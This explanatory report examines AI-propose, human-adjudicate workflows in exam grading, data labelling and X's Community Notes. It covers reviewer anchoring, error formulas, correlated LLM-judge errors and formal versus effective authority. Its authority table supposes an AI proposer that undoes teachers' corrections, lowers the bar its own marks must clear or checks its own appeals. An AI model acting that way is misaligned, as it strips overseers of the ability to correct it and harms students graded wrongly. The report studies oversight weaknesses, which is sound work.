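# Propose-then-adjudicate workflows in AI-assisted grading, verification and moderation: authority, errors and audit

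## What a propose-then-adjudicate workflow is

A propose-then-adjudicate workflow splits a decision into two steps. A proposer, here usually an AI system, puts forward a judgment on a case, such as a mark for an exam answer, a rating of whether a claim is true, or a note to attach to a misleading post. An adjudicator (or reviewer), who is a person or a group of people, then approves, changes or rejects the proposal. The main attraction is speed, because checking a draft usually takes less time than judging from scratch. Statistical offices used the arrangement before AI, with two clerks, and had measured its main weakness by the 1960s.

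### One mark, followed through

Suppose a student answers a five-part exam question and gets four parts right, which makes the answer worth 8 out of 10. A grading program proposes 5. The teacher opens the answer, sees the 5 next to it, spots the one wrong part and clicks accept, so the student gets a 5.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) put this case to 1,339 teachers in Greece, along with the reverse case, in which only one part was right and the same 5 was too high. The task was easier than real marking because the exercise listed which parts were correct, but the teachers' own marks still leaned strongly toward the 5.

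Whoever designs the workflow must first set a routing rule, which determines which answers a person reviews and which the AI settles alone. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading short exam answers at Stockholm University that computes a confidence score for each mark and accepts the mark automatically if the score is 0.50 or higher. In a replay of a spring 2025 exam, the system sent 29 of 180 test answers to the teacher and accepted the other 151 marks without review.

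In one example, the system then proposes 1 mark out of 3 with a confidence of 0.34, so the answer goes to the teacher, who sees the proposed mark, the words in the answer that most influenced it, and draft feedback for the student. The teacher confirms or corrects the mark and can add a comment.

Designers also have to choose a default, meaning the outcome when nobody acts, and workflows that look alike can have opposite defaults. In the Stockholm system, a confident mark stands unless a teacher steps in, so a bad mark can get through if the teacher is inattentive. In Community Notes, volunteers on the social network X write and rate notes that add context to posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI programs have also been able to propose notes since September 2025, choosing posts from feeds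 based on users' requests for notes. A note is shown to the wider public only if contributors who normally disagree with each other both find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings, so even a good note stays hidden if raters don't pay attention to it.

A default can also take effect after a set time. In February 2026 X added Community Notes that a language model drafts and then rewrites in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) report in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the status of such a note locks after two weeks without changes.

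The student with the 5 may be able to appeal. The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS) argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people need an explanation clear enough to let them challenge a decision. Raikote and colleagues mention grading systems in which teachers review only the marks that students dispute. This takes little of teachers' time, but errors in a student's favor will mostly stay in the record, because a student whose 2-point answer earned a 5 has little reason to complain.

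The last part of the workflow is reuse, in which the adjudicator's decisions help train later proposers. The Stockholm system stores each correction next to the mark it replaced, as training data for later versions of the grader. An earlier paper from the same group, *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), presents this loop as a way to gradually widen what the grader can safely settle alone. For Community Notes, which has a similar loop, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training note-writing models on the community's ratings. The largest AI writer on X now uses a model with extra training on Community Notes data.

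### What it is not

If the AI's mark goes straight into the gradebook, the AI is deciding alone. A single system can decide some marks alone and propose others for a teacher to review, as happened with the 29 and the 151 answers in Stockholm. A claim that "a teacher reviews the grades" may then be true of only the smaller group.

In another arrangement, the teacher marks the answer without seeing the AI's mark, and someone then compares the two. If the teacher gives an 8 and the AI gives a 5, the comparison reveals a disagreement that needs settling. If the teacher had seen the 5 first, they might not have given an 8.

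The AI can also come in last. In a university course in autumn 2025, the experiment in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) gave eleven teaching assistants a browser extension that showed AI-drafted feedback only after they had finished grading. The draft came too late to influence the mark, although it consisted of comments for the student and was not a check on the mark. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a propose-then-adjudicate workflow proper, in which the model proposes both scores and feedback and the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. The human grader has the same formal authority in both designs, but in the second the AI's proposal comes before the grader's decision.

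### Dependent and independent review

The terms for this difference come from census work. Statistical offices have to turn written answers, such as job titles, into category numbers, and the clerks who do this "coding" make many mistakes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, calls error rates of 10 to 20 percent for occupation and industry "not uncommon". So the offices had a second clerk check the first. In dependent review, which Lyberg calls "verification", the second clerk sees the first clerk's number and decides whether it is right. In independent review, one or more further clerks code the same answer without seeing the earlier number, and the final number is chosen by a rule, usually a majority vote. A version that takes less labor starts with two clerks and brings in a third only if they disagree.

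Statistics Sweden had largely taken dependent checking for granted until results from the US Census Bureau, which had used independent checking in its 1960 census, led it to re-examine the method. In 1967 three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of schedules from the 1965 Swedish census, and the office treated their majority answer as the truth. For an easy item, a person's relationship to the head of the household, dependent checking had cut the errors in one subsample from 19 to 9. For industry, a harder three-digit code, it had cut them only from 80 to 53. The office adopted the rule of thumb that a dependent check leaves about half of all wrong codes uncorrected. Lyberg concedes that the evaluation probably makes the checkers look somewhat worse than they were, since a majority of three is not always right. Even so, the direction of the result is hard to doubt, and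 Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, describe a dependent verifier's tendency to favor the original coder's work as already known from other kinds of data.

Independent review costs more, takes longer, and is slow to reveal a coder's declining performance. Cost kept Sweden from using it for the whole 1970 census. Coders can also agree on the wrong code. In one series of tests, the majority code was wrong in 0.7 to 1.8 percent of cases, and two careless coders who skip the same instruction can outvote a careful one. Similarly, if an AI and a teacher misread an ambiguous answer in the same way, independent review would miss the error.

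The Swedes also used a form of routing in a 1978 survey of household spending. A computer dictionary coded the 65 percent of purchases it could match, with an error rate under 1 percent, and clerks coded the rest.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of dependent verification to people who review AI suggestions. Its 2,784 online participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the figures to control the errors. They counted two kinds of reviewer error. In grading, a reviewer who leaves a proposed 5 on work worth 8 undercorrects, and one who changes a fair 8 to a 6 overcorrects. Assessing a reviewer requires both counts, because someone who rejects everything never undercorrects.

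### How a proposal moves the reviewer

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgment. A teacher who would have given an 8 sees the 5 and settles on 6.5. Psychologists measure the pull with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

For this teacher that is (6.5 − 8) / (5 − 8), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the teacher ignored the advice, and 1 means the teacher adopted it completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate shown. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

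A rational person would give advice roughly half the weight if it is well meant and independent of their own estimate. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite finds that people typically move only about 30 percent of the way toward advice. This movement does harm when the proposal is wrong and the reviewer cannot tell. It is also hard to measure, because the formula needs an initial judgment and the teacher never records one in ordinary dependent review. If the log shows a 5 proposed and a 6.5 entered, the change looks like a conscientious correction whether or not the proposal influenced the teacher's mark.

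Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept an automated output and discount the evidence against it. For example, a pathologist may reach the right answer unaided, then abandon it after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of such reversals at about 7 percent. Anchoring can also happen without a machine, as when a colleague's grade of 5 influences a teacher's own. In the Greek experiment, Goulas and colleagues randomly told teachers that the same 5 came from a colleague or from an AI, so the two effects can be separated. The influence common to both labels is anchoring, and any difference between them is the effect of believing that a machine produced the number.

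Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, defines two kinds of error that follow from reliance on an aid. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when the teacher accepts the 5. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't raise it. For example, if a program flags weak passages in an essay but not an invented source, a teacher who reads only the flagged passages will miss the source too.

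In Skitka's experiment, 80 undergraduates used a simple flight simulator, and half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. On six of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce the event. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the monitor gave a wrong directive, which students followed an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that the gauges in front of them were always accurate. They also underestimated the monitor's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when it was right 94 percent of the time. Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent such errors. Students with the monitor still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, even though it led to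 errors that were rare without it. The students also had a joystick task competing for their attention, so the exact rates should not be applied to a teacher grading exams.

Omission errors are harder for designers of review screens to handle, because a problem the AI never flagged doesn't appear in the log of approvals and rejections. An accepted score of 5 is recorded there, so someone can recheck it.

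### Outputs that are hard to check

AI developers also use the workflow in training, which relies partly on people's ratings of model outputs. When the output is a long program or a technical argument, a rater may lack the time or knowledge to judge it unaided, so a model drafts an assessment and the rater rules on it. But the rater then has to check an assessment that they could not easily have made themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes. Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then give the operator what she called "an impossible task", monitoring whether the system is working.

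In most grading and moderation, reviewers do catch errors, but they catch fewer as checking gets harder. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants correctly handled 82 percent of the suggestions with garbled digits, but only 31 percent when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. The participants were crowd workers who had completed a short tutorial, and specialists would presumably do better on the rules. But developers turn to AI proposals where specialists are scarce or struggling.

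One of the two most important questions about any such workflow is who really decides, since the person with the formal right to decide may have little influence on the outcome. When police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending, officers kept the final say over custody but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS calls human decisions influenced in this way "quasi-automation", and wants organisations to presume that a process is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations.

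If the AI proposes a wrong mark, the teacher may catch it or the student may appeal. Otherwise the mark stays in the gradebook, and if a developer trains on approved marks, it becomes an example of correct grading for the next model. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that errors in AI-suggested labels follow a more regular pattern than the errors of people working alone, which are closer to random. Random errors partly cancel out in a large set of marks. But if an AI grader is consistently too harsh on one kind of answer and teachers don't correct it, those errors all lower the marks and don't cancel out.

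## Calculating how errors pass through review

Three rates determine whether a review removes more errors than it adds. The proposal error rate, e, is the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The wrongful change rate, o, is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects or makes wrong. Beck and colleagues measured both reviewer rates in their emissions experiment, where "undercorrection" is 1 − c and "overcorrection" is o. The worked cases below use invented round numbers.

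### The formula and its break-even point

Take a yes/no judgment, such as whether a claim is true. A wrong answer can reach the record in two ways. Either the AI is wrong and the reviewer lets it through, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of cases, or the AI is right and the reviewer overturns it, which happens in a share (1 − e)o. Adding the two gives

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Without review the error rate is simply e, so review helps only if

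e·c > (1 − e)o

To reduce errors overall, the reviewer has to correct more proposals than they spoil. The break-even AI error rate is o/(c + o), where c is the share of wrong proposals the reviewer corrects and o is the share of right ones they spoil. A reviewer who corrects 60 percent of wrong proposals and spoils 2 percent of right ones reduces errors if the AI is wrong more than about 3.2 percent of the time, and adds errors if it is wrong less often than that.

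Suppose this reviewer works through 10,000 proposals from an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The reviewer lets through 400 of the 1,000 wrong proposals and wrongly changes 180 of the 9,000 right ones, which leaves 580 errors instead of 1,000.

Now suppose the developer improves the AI until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 30 percent of them. Then 70 of the 100 wrong proposals get through and the reviewer wrongly changes 198 of the 9,900 right ones, so review raises the number of errors from 100 to 268.

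The lower catch rate accounts for little of this. If the reviewer still caught 60 percent of errors, there would still be 238 errors after review. Most of them come from the reviewer wrongly changing 2 percent of the 9,900 correct proposals. When the AI is very accurate, preventing needless changes is therefore more useful than making reviewers more suspicious.

The count also gives all errors equal weight. In the second case the reviewer repairs 30 proposals and spoils 198, so the review is still worthwhile if missing a wrong proposal does more than 6.6 times as much harm as spoiling a right one. That could easily be true of a missed cancer, but it seems very unlikely for exam marks, where a wrong mark does the same harm whoever caused it.

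In a yes/no task, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With marks, a teacher may notice that a 5 is too low for an answer worth 8 and then enter a 7. Let r be the share of caught errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The formula becomes

final error = e(1 − c·r) + (1 − e)o

and review helps only if e·c·r > (1 − e)o. If r is 80 percent, the first example ends with 700 errors: 400 that the reviewer missed, 120 that they noticed but replaced with another wrong answer, and 180 that they introduced. The formula counts the 7 as no better than the 5, although it is closer to the truth, so anyone checking marks should also look at the average distance from the right mark. Published catch rates may leave r out. Beck and colleagues counted an error as caught once a participant called the suggestion incorrect, and some participants never had to supply the right figure.

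### What happens when errors are rare

In the second example, the catch rate is assumed to fall as the AI improves, because people searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate.

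Experts also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in this set.

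This could happen because searchers get worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found a large shift, of 1.80 standard deviations, toward demanding more evidence, and no reliable loss of ability to tell targets from everything else.

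This makes the second example look too pessimistic, because a reviewer who needs more evidence before rejecting a proposal should also wrongly change fewer correct ones. The standard model of such decisions represents the evidence for wrong and correct proposals as two bell curves of equal width. In that model, a reviewer whose catch rate falls from 60 to 30 percent with no loss of ability would cut wrongful changes from 2 percent to about 0.23 percent. The review would then end with about 93 errors, slightly better than no review. The total reaches 268 only if the reviewer misses more errors and still makes wrongful changes at the old rate.

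| Illustration, 10,000 cases | Wrong proposals | Missed | Spoiled by the reviewer | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 10%, c = 60%, o = 2% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| e = 1%, c = 30%, o = 2% | 100 | 70 | 198 | 268 |
| e = 1%, c = 30%, o = 0.23% | 100 | 70 | 23 | 93 |

The size of the low-prevalence effect is less certain than its existence. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which suggests that 1.80 is too high, and Caruso and colleagues could analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. Most of the experiments put a target in 2 to 5 percent of trials. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Graders and moderators seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. All of this research concerns visual search, which differs considerably from grading essays.

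Direct tests with AI proposals are scarce. The closest replications use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. According to *The message matters*, when cancers are rare and the software fails to mark one, people miss it more often than they would without the software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's alertness fades quickly.

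Beck and colleagues found no comparable effect. Their participants did about equally well on the last seven suggestions whether the first three had all been right or all been wrong. However, four of those seven were wrong, so the experiment didn't test how well people catch rare errors. Its catch rates may overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch in a workflow where the AI is usually right.

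*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that for these reasons verifying AI output can cost more as the AI improves. It cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant also rises. The number of errors also depends on volume. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because when the cases they are looking for are rare, all of them are biased toward missing those cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 percent of them on average, and majority votes of seven missed even more, because a majority vote amplifies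 any mistake that most of its members make.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, where 20 percent of the unlabeled images showed cancerous cells. They varied the share of cancerous cells among the extra images that people got feedback on. Raising that share from 20 to 50 percent cut misses and increased false alarms, so c and o rose together.

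### Two independent judgments

Suppose a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. The AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the first person 15 percent, and the second person 10 percent.

If the AI's and the human's errors are uncorrelated, the human is also wrong on 15 percent of the AI's 1,000 mistakes. In a yes/no task two wrong answers match, so those 150 errors pass with no further check. The AI and the human disagree on another 2,200 cases, and the third person gets 220 of these wrong. In total, about 370 errors remain.

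But a badly worded question can mislead both an AI and a person. Suppose the human still has an overall error rate of 15 percent but errs on 40 percent of the AI's mistakes. Then 400 shared errors pass unnoticed, the third person gets 170 of 1,700 disagreements wrong, and about 570 errors remain. At these rates, the number of remaining errors is 250 + 800s, where s is the share of the AI's mistakes that the human repeats.

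The overlap also makes the workflow look better, even though the number of errors has risen by half. The AI and the human now agree on 83 percent of cases instead of 78, and the third person has less to do. The workflow produces 570 errors, almost the same as the 580 from dependent review in the first example, but takes considerably more work.

Errors are easier to catch in tasks with many possible outcomes, because two wrong judgments are less likely to match. If the AI gives a 5 and the teacher a 6 for an answer worth 8, both are wrong, but their disagreement sends the answer to the third person.

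*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured error rates for separate judgments. On 1,918 AI-written sentences, a fact-checking AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual human raters 75.1 percent. Using the human raters' majority vote where the AI was least confident raised accuracy slightly, to 89.3 percent. This worked partly because human accuracy fell less than the AI's on those sentences, so their errors did not fully overlap. The human raters were much less accurate than the human in the illustration.

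### Several reviews in a row

Suppose 1,000 wrong proposals go through two reviews, each of which misses 40 percent. If the misses are independent, 400 errors get past the first reviewer and 160 get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 80 percent of what the first missed, 320 remain. The higher number is more realistic, since errors that survive the first review tend to be hard to catch.

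This calculation leaves out wrongful changes, which matter more with each stage. In the first 10,000-case example, one review left 580 errors, of which the reviewer missed 400 and introduced 180. A second reviewer with the same rates and independent misses would reduce the total to about 420. But if the second reviewer misses 80 percent of the 400 errors and catches 60 percent of the 180, then 320 and 72 remain. The second reviewer also introduces 188 new errors, which brings the total back to 580.

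Even if all misses are independent, adding more reviews at these rates will not bring the total below about 323. That total corresponds to the break-even rate of 3.2 percent, at which each new reviewer spoils as many answers as they repair.

A second reviewer may also try less hard because someone has already checked. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* by having pairs of people search simulated mammograms one after the other. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of slacking when they couldn't. Even so, those who saw the marks detected as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs found more than people working alone.

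Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses adhered to double-checking medication more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

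### Why one model's errors are worse than scattered ones

Using another AI as the second reviewer saves labor, but AI models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

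The problem extends to grading. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several AI systems score texts against rubrics, including students' chemistry answers. On the most confident errors of one system, Jev, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, where independent errors would give 50.3 percent. This overlap is somewhat surprising because Jev, unlike a language model, is a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text.

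Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is really worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine models with φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only about two effective votes from 32 models.

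Kohli used language questions on which people often disagree and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli's estimate for panels of people is 4.0 to 5.8, so people's errors also overlap, but less than the models' do.

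One-sided errors from a single AI can also distort averages. Suppose a school averages 400 marks. If the errors are random, with a standard deviation of one point, the average will typically be off by about 0.05 points. If the AI marks every answer half a point too low and teachers accept the marks, the average will be off by half a point, and collecting more marks won't reduce that error.

Shared proposals also make reviewers agree with one another more often. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people per excerpt. Only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five people when none had seen the labels, compared with 38 percent when the screen highlighted them in advance.

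In another condition, people saw the suggestions as text. They applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 19 excerpts by majority vote, compared with 4 without suggestions. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its labels hadn't changed. The task was subjective, so the new labels aren't necessarily worse. But agreement among people who saw the same proposals can't show that the proposals are right.

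Hiding the proposals removes this influence, but agreement between two AI systems is still weak evidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models agree, nothing is flagged, whether they are both right or share an error.

### When a team beats its better member

The break-even formula compares review with the AI working alone. A human-AI team can much more easily beat a person working alone. In the second example, the team makes 268 errors, which is far fewer than the 1,500 that a person who is wrong 15 percent of the time would make, but more than the 100 the AI made without help.

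Experiments show the same pattern on average. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It reported differences as g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one judgment task from the analysis in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, the person alone 55 percent, and the team 69 percent.

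The losses came in decision tasks, which include most grading and moderation, while teams gained in creating content. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than either alone when the person was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, which left open the possibility that the losses were disappearing.

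More recent evidence makes that look unlikely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments had measured the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each step. Results varied widely between experiments, and many experiments did not involve a person approving a proposal, so the average can't predict how well a particular workflow will do.

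*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports "synergy" of 16 to 24 percentage points over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found a gain on that comparison, so the two results do not conflict. One of the 2026 paper's results does favor teams, since people working with the AI improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams also did better relative to their stronger member when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

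## Assigning authority at each step

A school that requires teachers to approve every AI mark gives them the decision on each mark but leaves several other powers unassigned. Someone also has to choose which answers the program marks, decide what happens to a mark that no teacher opens, and hear student complaints. If the school doesn't assign these powers, they tend to fall to whoever set up the software.

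The table lists eight powers, with examples from exam grading. Overriding means reopening a decision on one's own initiative, while an appeal begins with the person affected.

| Power | If nobody holds it | If the proposer holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Teachers review whatever is on top of the pile | Answers on which the AI is confidently wrong never reach a teacher |
| Proposing | Teachers mark everything from scratch | This is the normal arrangement, but teachers may not consider marks the AI didn't propose |
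| Setting the default | A factory setting settles every mark that nobody opens | The AI's mark stands whenever teachers are busy |
| Deciding | Drafts reach the gradebook without anyone's approval | The AI decides alone and the review is for show |
| Overriding | A mark that everyone knows is wrong stays in the record | The AI can undo a teacher's correction |
| Hearing appeals | A student with a wrong 5 has nobody to ask | The model that made the error checks it and will probably repeat it |
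| Changing the rules | An outdated rubric or threshold stays in force | The AI can lower the bar that its own marks have to clear |
| Retraining the proposer | The same errors return every term | The AI's own marks become its examples of correct grading |

Giving the proposer one of these powers can be reasonable, but some combinations are riskier than they look. The Stockholm grader's confidence score determines both which marks a teacher sees and which stand by default, so the grader can in effect decide marks alone. Whoever sets the confidence threshold therefore has a large influence on whether the grader or a teacher decides a mark, even without reading any answers.

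Appeals need similar care. If a school sends disputed marks to a second AI model so that the first doesn't check its own work, the second may well confirm the first one's mistake, because AI models tend to share errors.

### Formal and effective authority

Someone can have the right to decide and still have little influence over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from "real" authority, which this report calls effective authority. In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent recommends one. Both can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks the project that suits her best, whatever the agent recommended. If she doesn't, she approves the recommendation because choosing blindly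 could turn out worse, so the agent effectively makes the decision.

Suppose a teacher has time to work out the right mark for 20 percent of the answers, and the grading program's marks are well founded for 90 percent. The teacher's judgment then determines 20 percent of the marks, and well-founded program marks make up another 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. The teacher signs all the marks, including the remaining 8 percent, where the program's mark is not well founded and the teacher had no time to work out the right one.

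How hard the principal looks depends on what she gains by being informed:

value of being informed = (1 − a·m) × B

Here B is the value of her best choice, a is the chance that the agent is informed, and m is the average share of B that she gets from the agent's favorite choice. If a is 0.6 and m is 0.5, being informed is worth 0.70B to her. If a better agent raises a to 0.95 and m to 0.9, being informed is worth only 0.145B, about a fifth as much. A reviewer with a better proposer therefore has good reason to check less, and effective authority moves to the proposer even if no one becomes lazy or biased. This weaker incentive to check adds to the low-prevalence effect.

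Other conditions move authority in the same direction. A principal with too many activities to supervise approves many poor projects, and one who has to decide quickly makes only a cursory check. In Aghion and Tirole's example, outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. If several principals share the benefits, each may leave the checking to the others, but if their interests conflict and each has a veto, a rejection becomes more likely.

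An uninformed principal's one useful move is to withhold approval until the agent supplies evidence that rules out the harmful options. This works only if she can verify the evidence. *Transferable Control*, a later paper that builds on the same distinction, points out that the informed party may claim to have no useful information or hand over useless information. If a grading program quotes the line of the student's answer that supports each point, the teacher can check it, whereas a confidence score gives her very little to check.

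### Where the theory fits an AI proposer

The core of the argument requires only that checking takes effort and that the proposer usually has more information than a reviewer who hasn't checked. Both conditions hold for many AI systems. A program that has searched the web for evidence about a claim will often have more information about it than a volunteer with a minute to spare.

The theory's case for leaving the proposer alone applies much less well to AI. Employees who expect their boss to overrule them put less work into their proposals, and Aghion and Tirole treat this loss of initiative as a main drawback of close supervision. In their model, a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates have more reason to find things out when their manager has no time to interfere. A language model doesn't get discouraged when a teacher rejects its marks, so overloading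 the teacher has no such benefit. But the companies and developers who operate the AI do respond to incentives, and a workflow can reward or restrict them.

The agent in the model also recommends doing nothing when he is uninformed, since a bad project would hurt him too. An AI has no such stake, so its developers have to build in this restraint. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an AI note writer that can decline posts. It declined 29.0 percent of the posts it received because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9 percent for lack of evidence. Raters still considered many of its notes unnecessary.

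In the model, the principal knows how closely the agent's interests match her own. A school seldom knows this about a grading program. The match may be good for chemistry but poor for essays, and a software update can suddenly change it.

In the theory, deference is also a sensible response to ignorance, but this is often not true of people reviewing AI proposals. The Greek teachers whom Goulas and colleagues tested had a list of the correct parts in front of them and still leaned toward the proposed 5. Effective authority can therefore pass to a proposer that knows less than the reviewer, and giving the reviewer more information may not return it.

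### Community Notes, power by power

Community Notes is an unusually good case to examine because X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code. When X opened the program to AI writers in July 2025, it promised in its announcement "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (quoted in The Week, 2025).

| Power | Who holds it in Community Notes |
|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Users flag posts, and AI writers choose among the flagged posts. People can write about any post |
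| Proposing | People and AI writers |
| Setting the default | X, whose rules keep a note hidden until its score is high enough |
| Deciding | Human raters, through X's scoring formula |
| Overriding | Later raters, until the status locks. Writers can delete their own notes |
| Hearing appeals | In effect the raters again, since new ratings can change a status |
| Changing the rules | X |
| Retraining the proposer | Whoever operates the AI writer, using raters' past verdicts |

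Much of the evidence on AI writers comes from Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI. They run the system they describe, including its largest AI writer, the Community Writer.

**Choosing cases.** Users start the process by requesting a note on a post or asking X's chatbot whether it is true. X sorts these posts into four feeds. The smallest contains the posts in highest demand, about 430 a day, and the largest contains about 24,400 a day. An AI writer must have written at least 100 notes and have a decent record to get beyond the smallest feed. To use the largest, it also needs at least 100 more "helpful" than "not helpful" verdicts over 90 days.

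The Community Writer then discards most posts. Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the largest feed held 682,889 posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get a helpful note kept 116,649 of them, and the writing models drafted notes for 76,787. Automatic filters then checked whether raters would probably like the note, whether it repeated a recent mistake and, on posts with images or video, whether its sources supported it. Notes on 8,981 posts passed, or 1.3 percent of the feed, and 946 of those posts ended up with a helpful note. A discarded post can return in a smaller feed.

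**Proposing.** An AI writer must pass an automatically scored entry test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass an abuse classifier. Another model, trained on past ratings, estimates whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30 percent may score below the 5th percentile. These thresholds are fairly low, and only 5 of the 65 accounts that started the test failed this part. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 32 went on to publish.

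According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), newcomers to Community Notes must rate notes before they can write them. They gain points when their rating matches a note's eventual status, and can write once they have five points. This presumably weeds out careless raters, but it also rewards newcomers for guessing the outcome.

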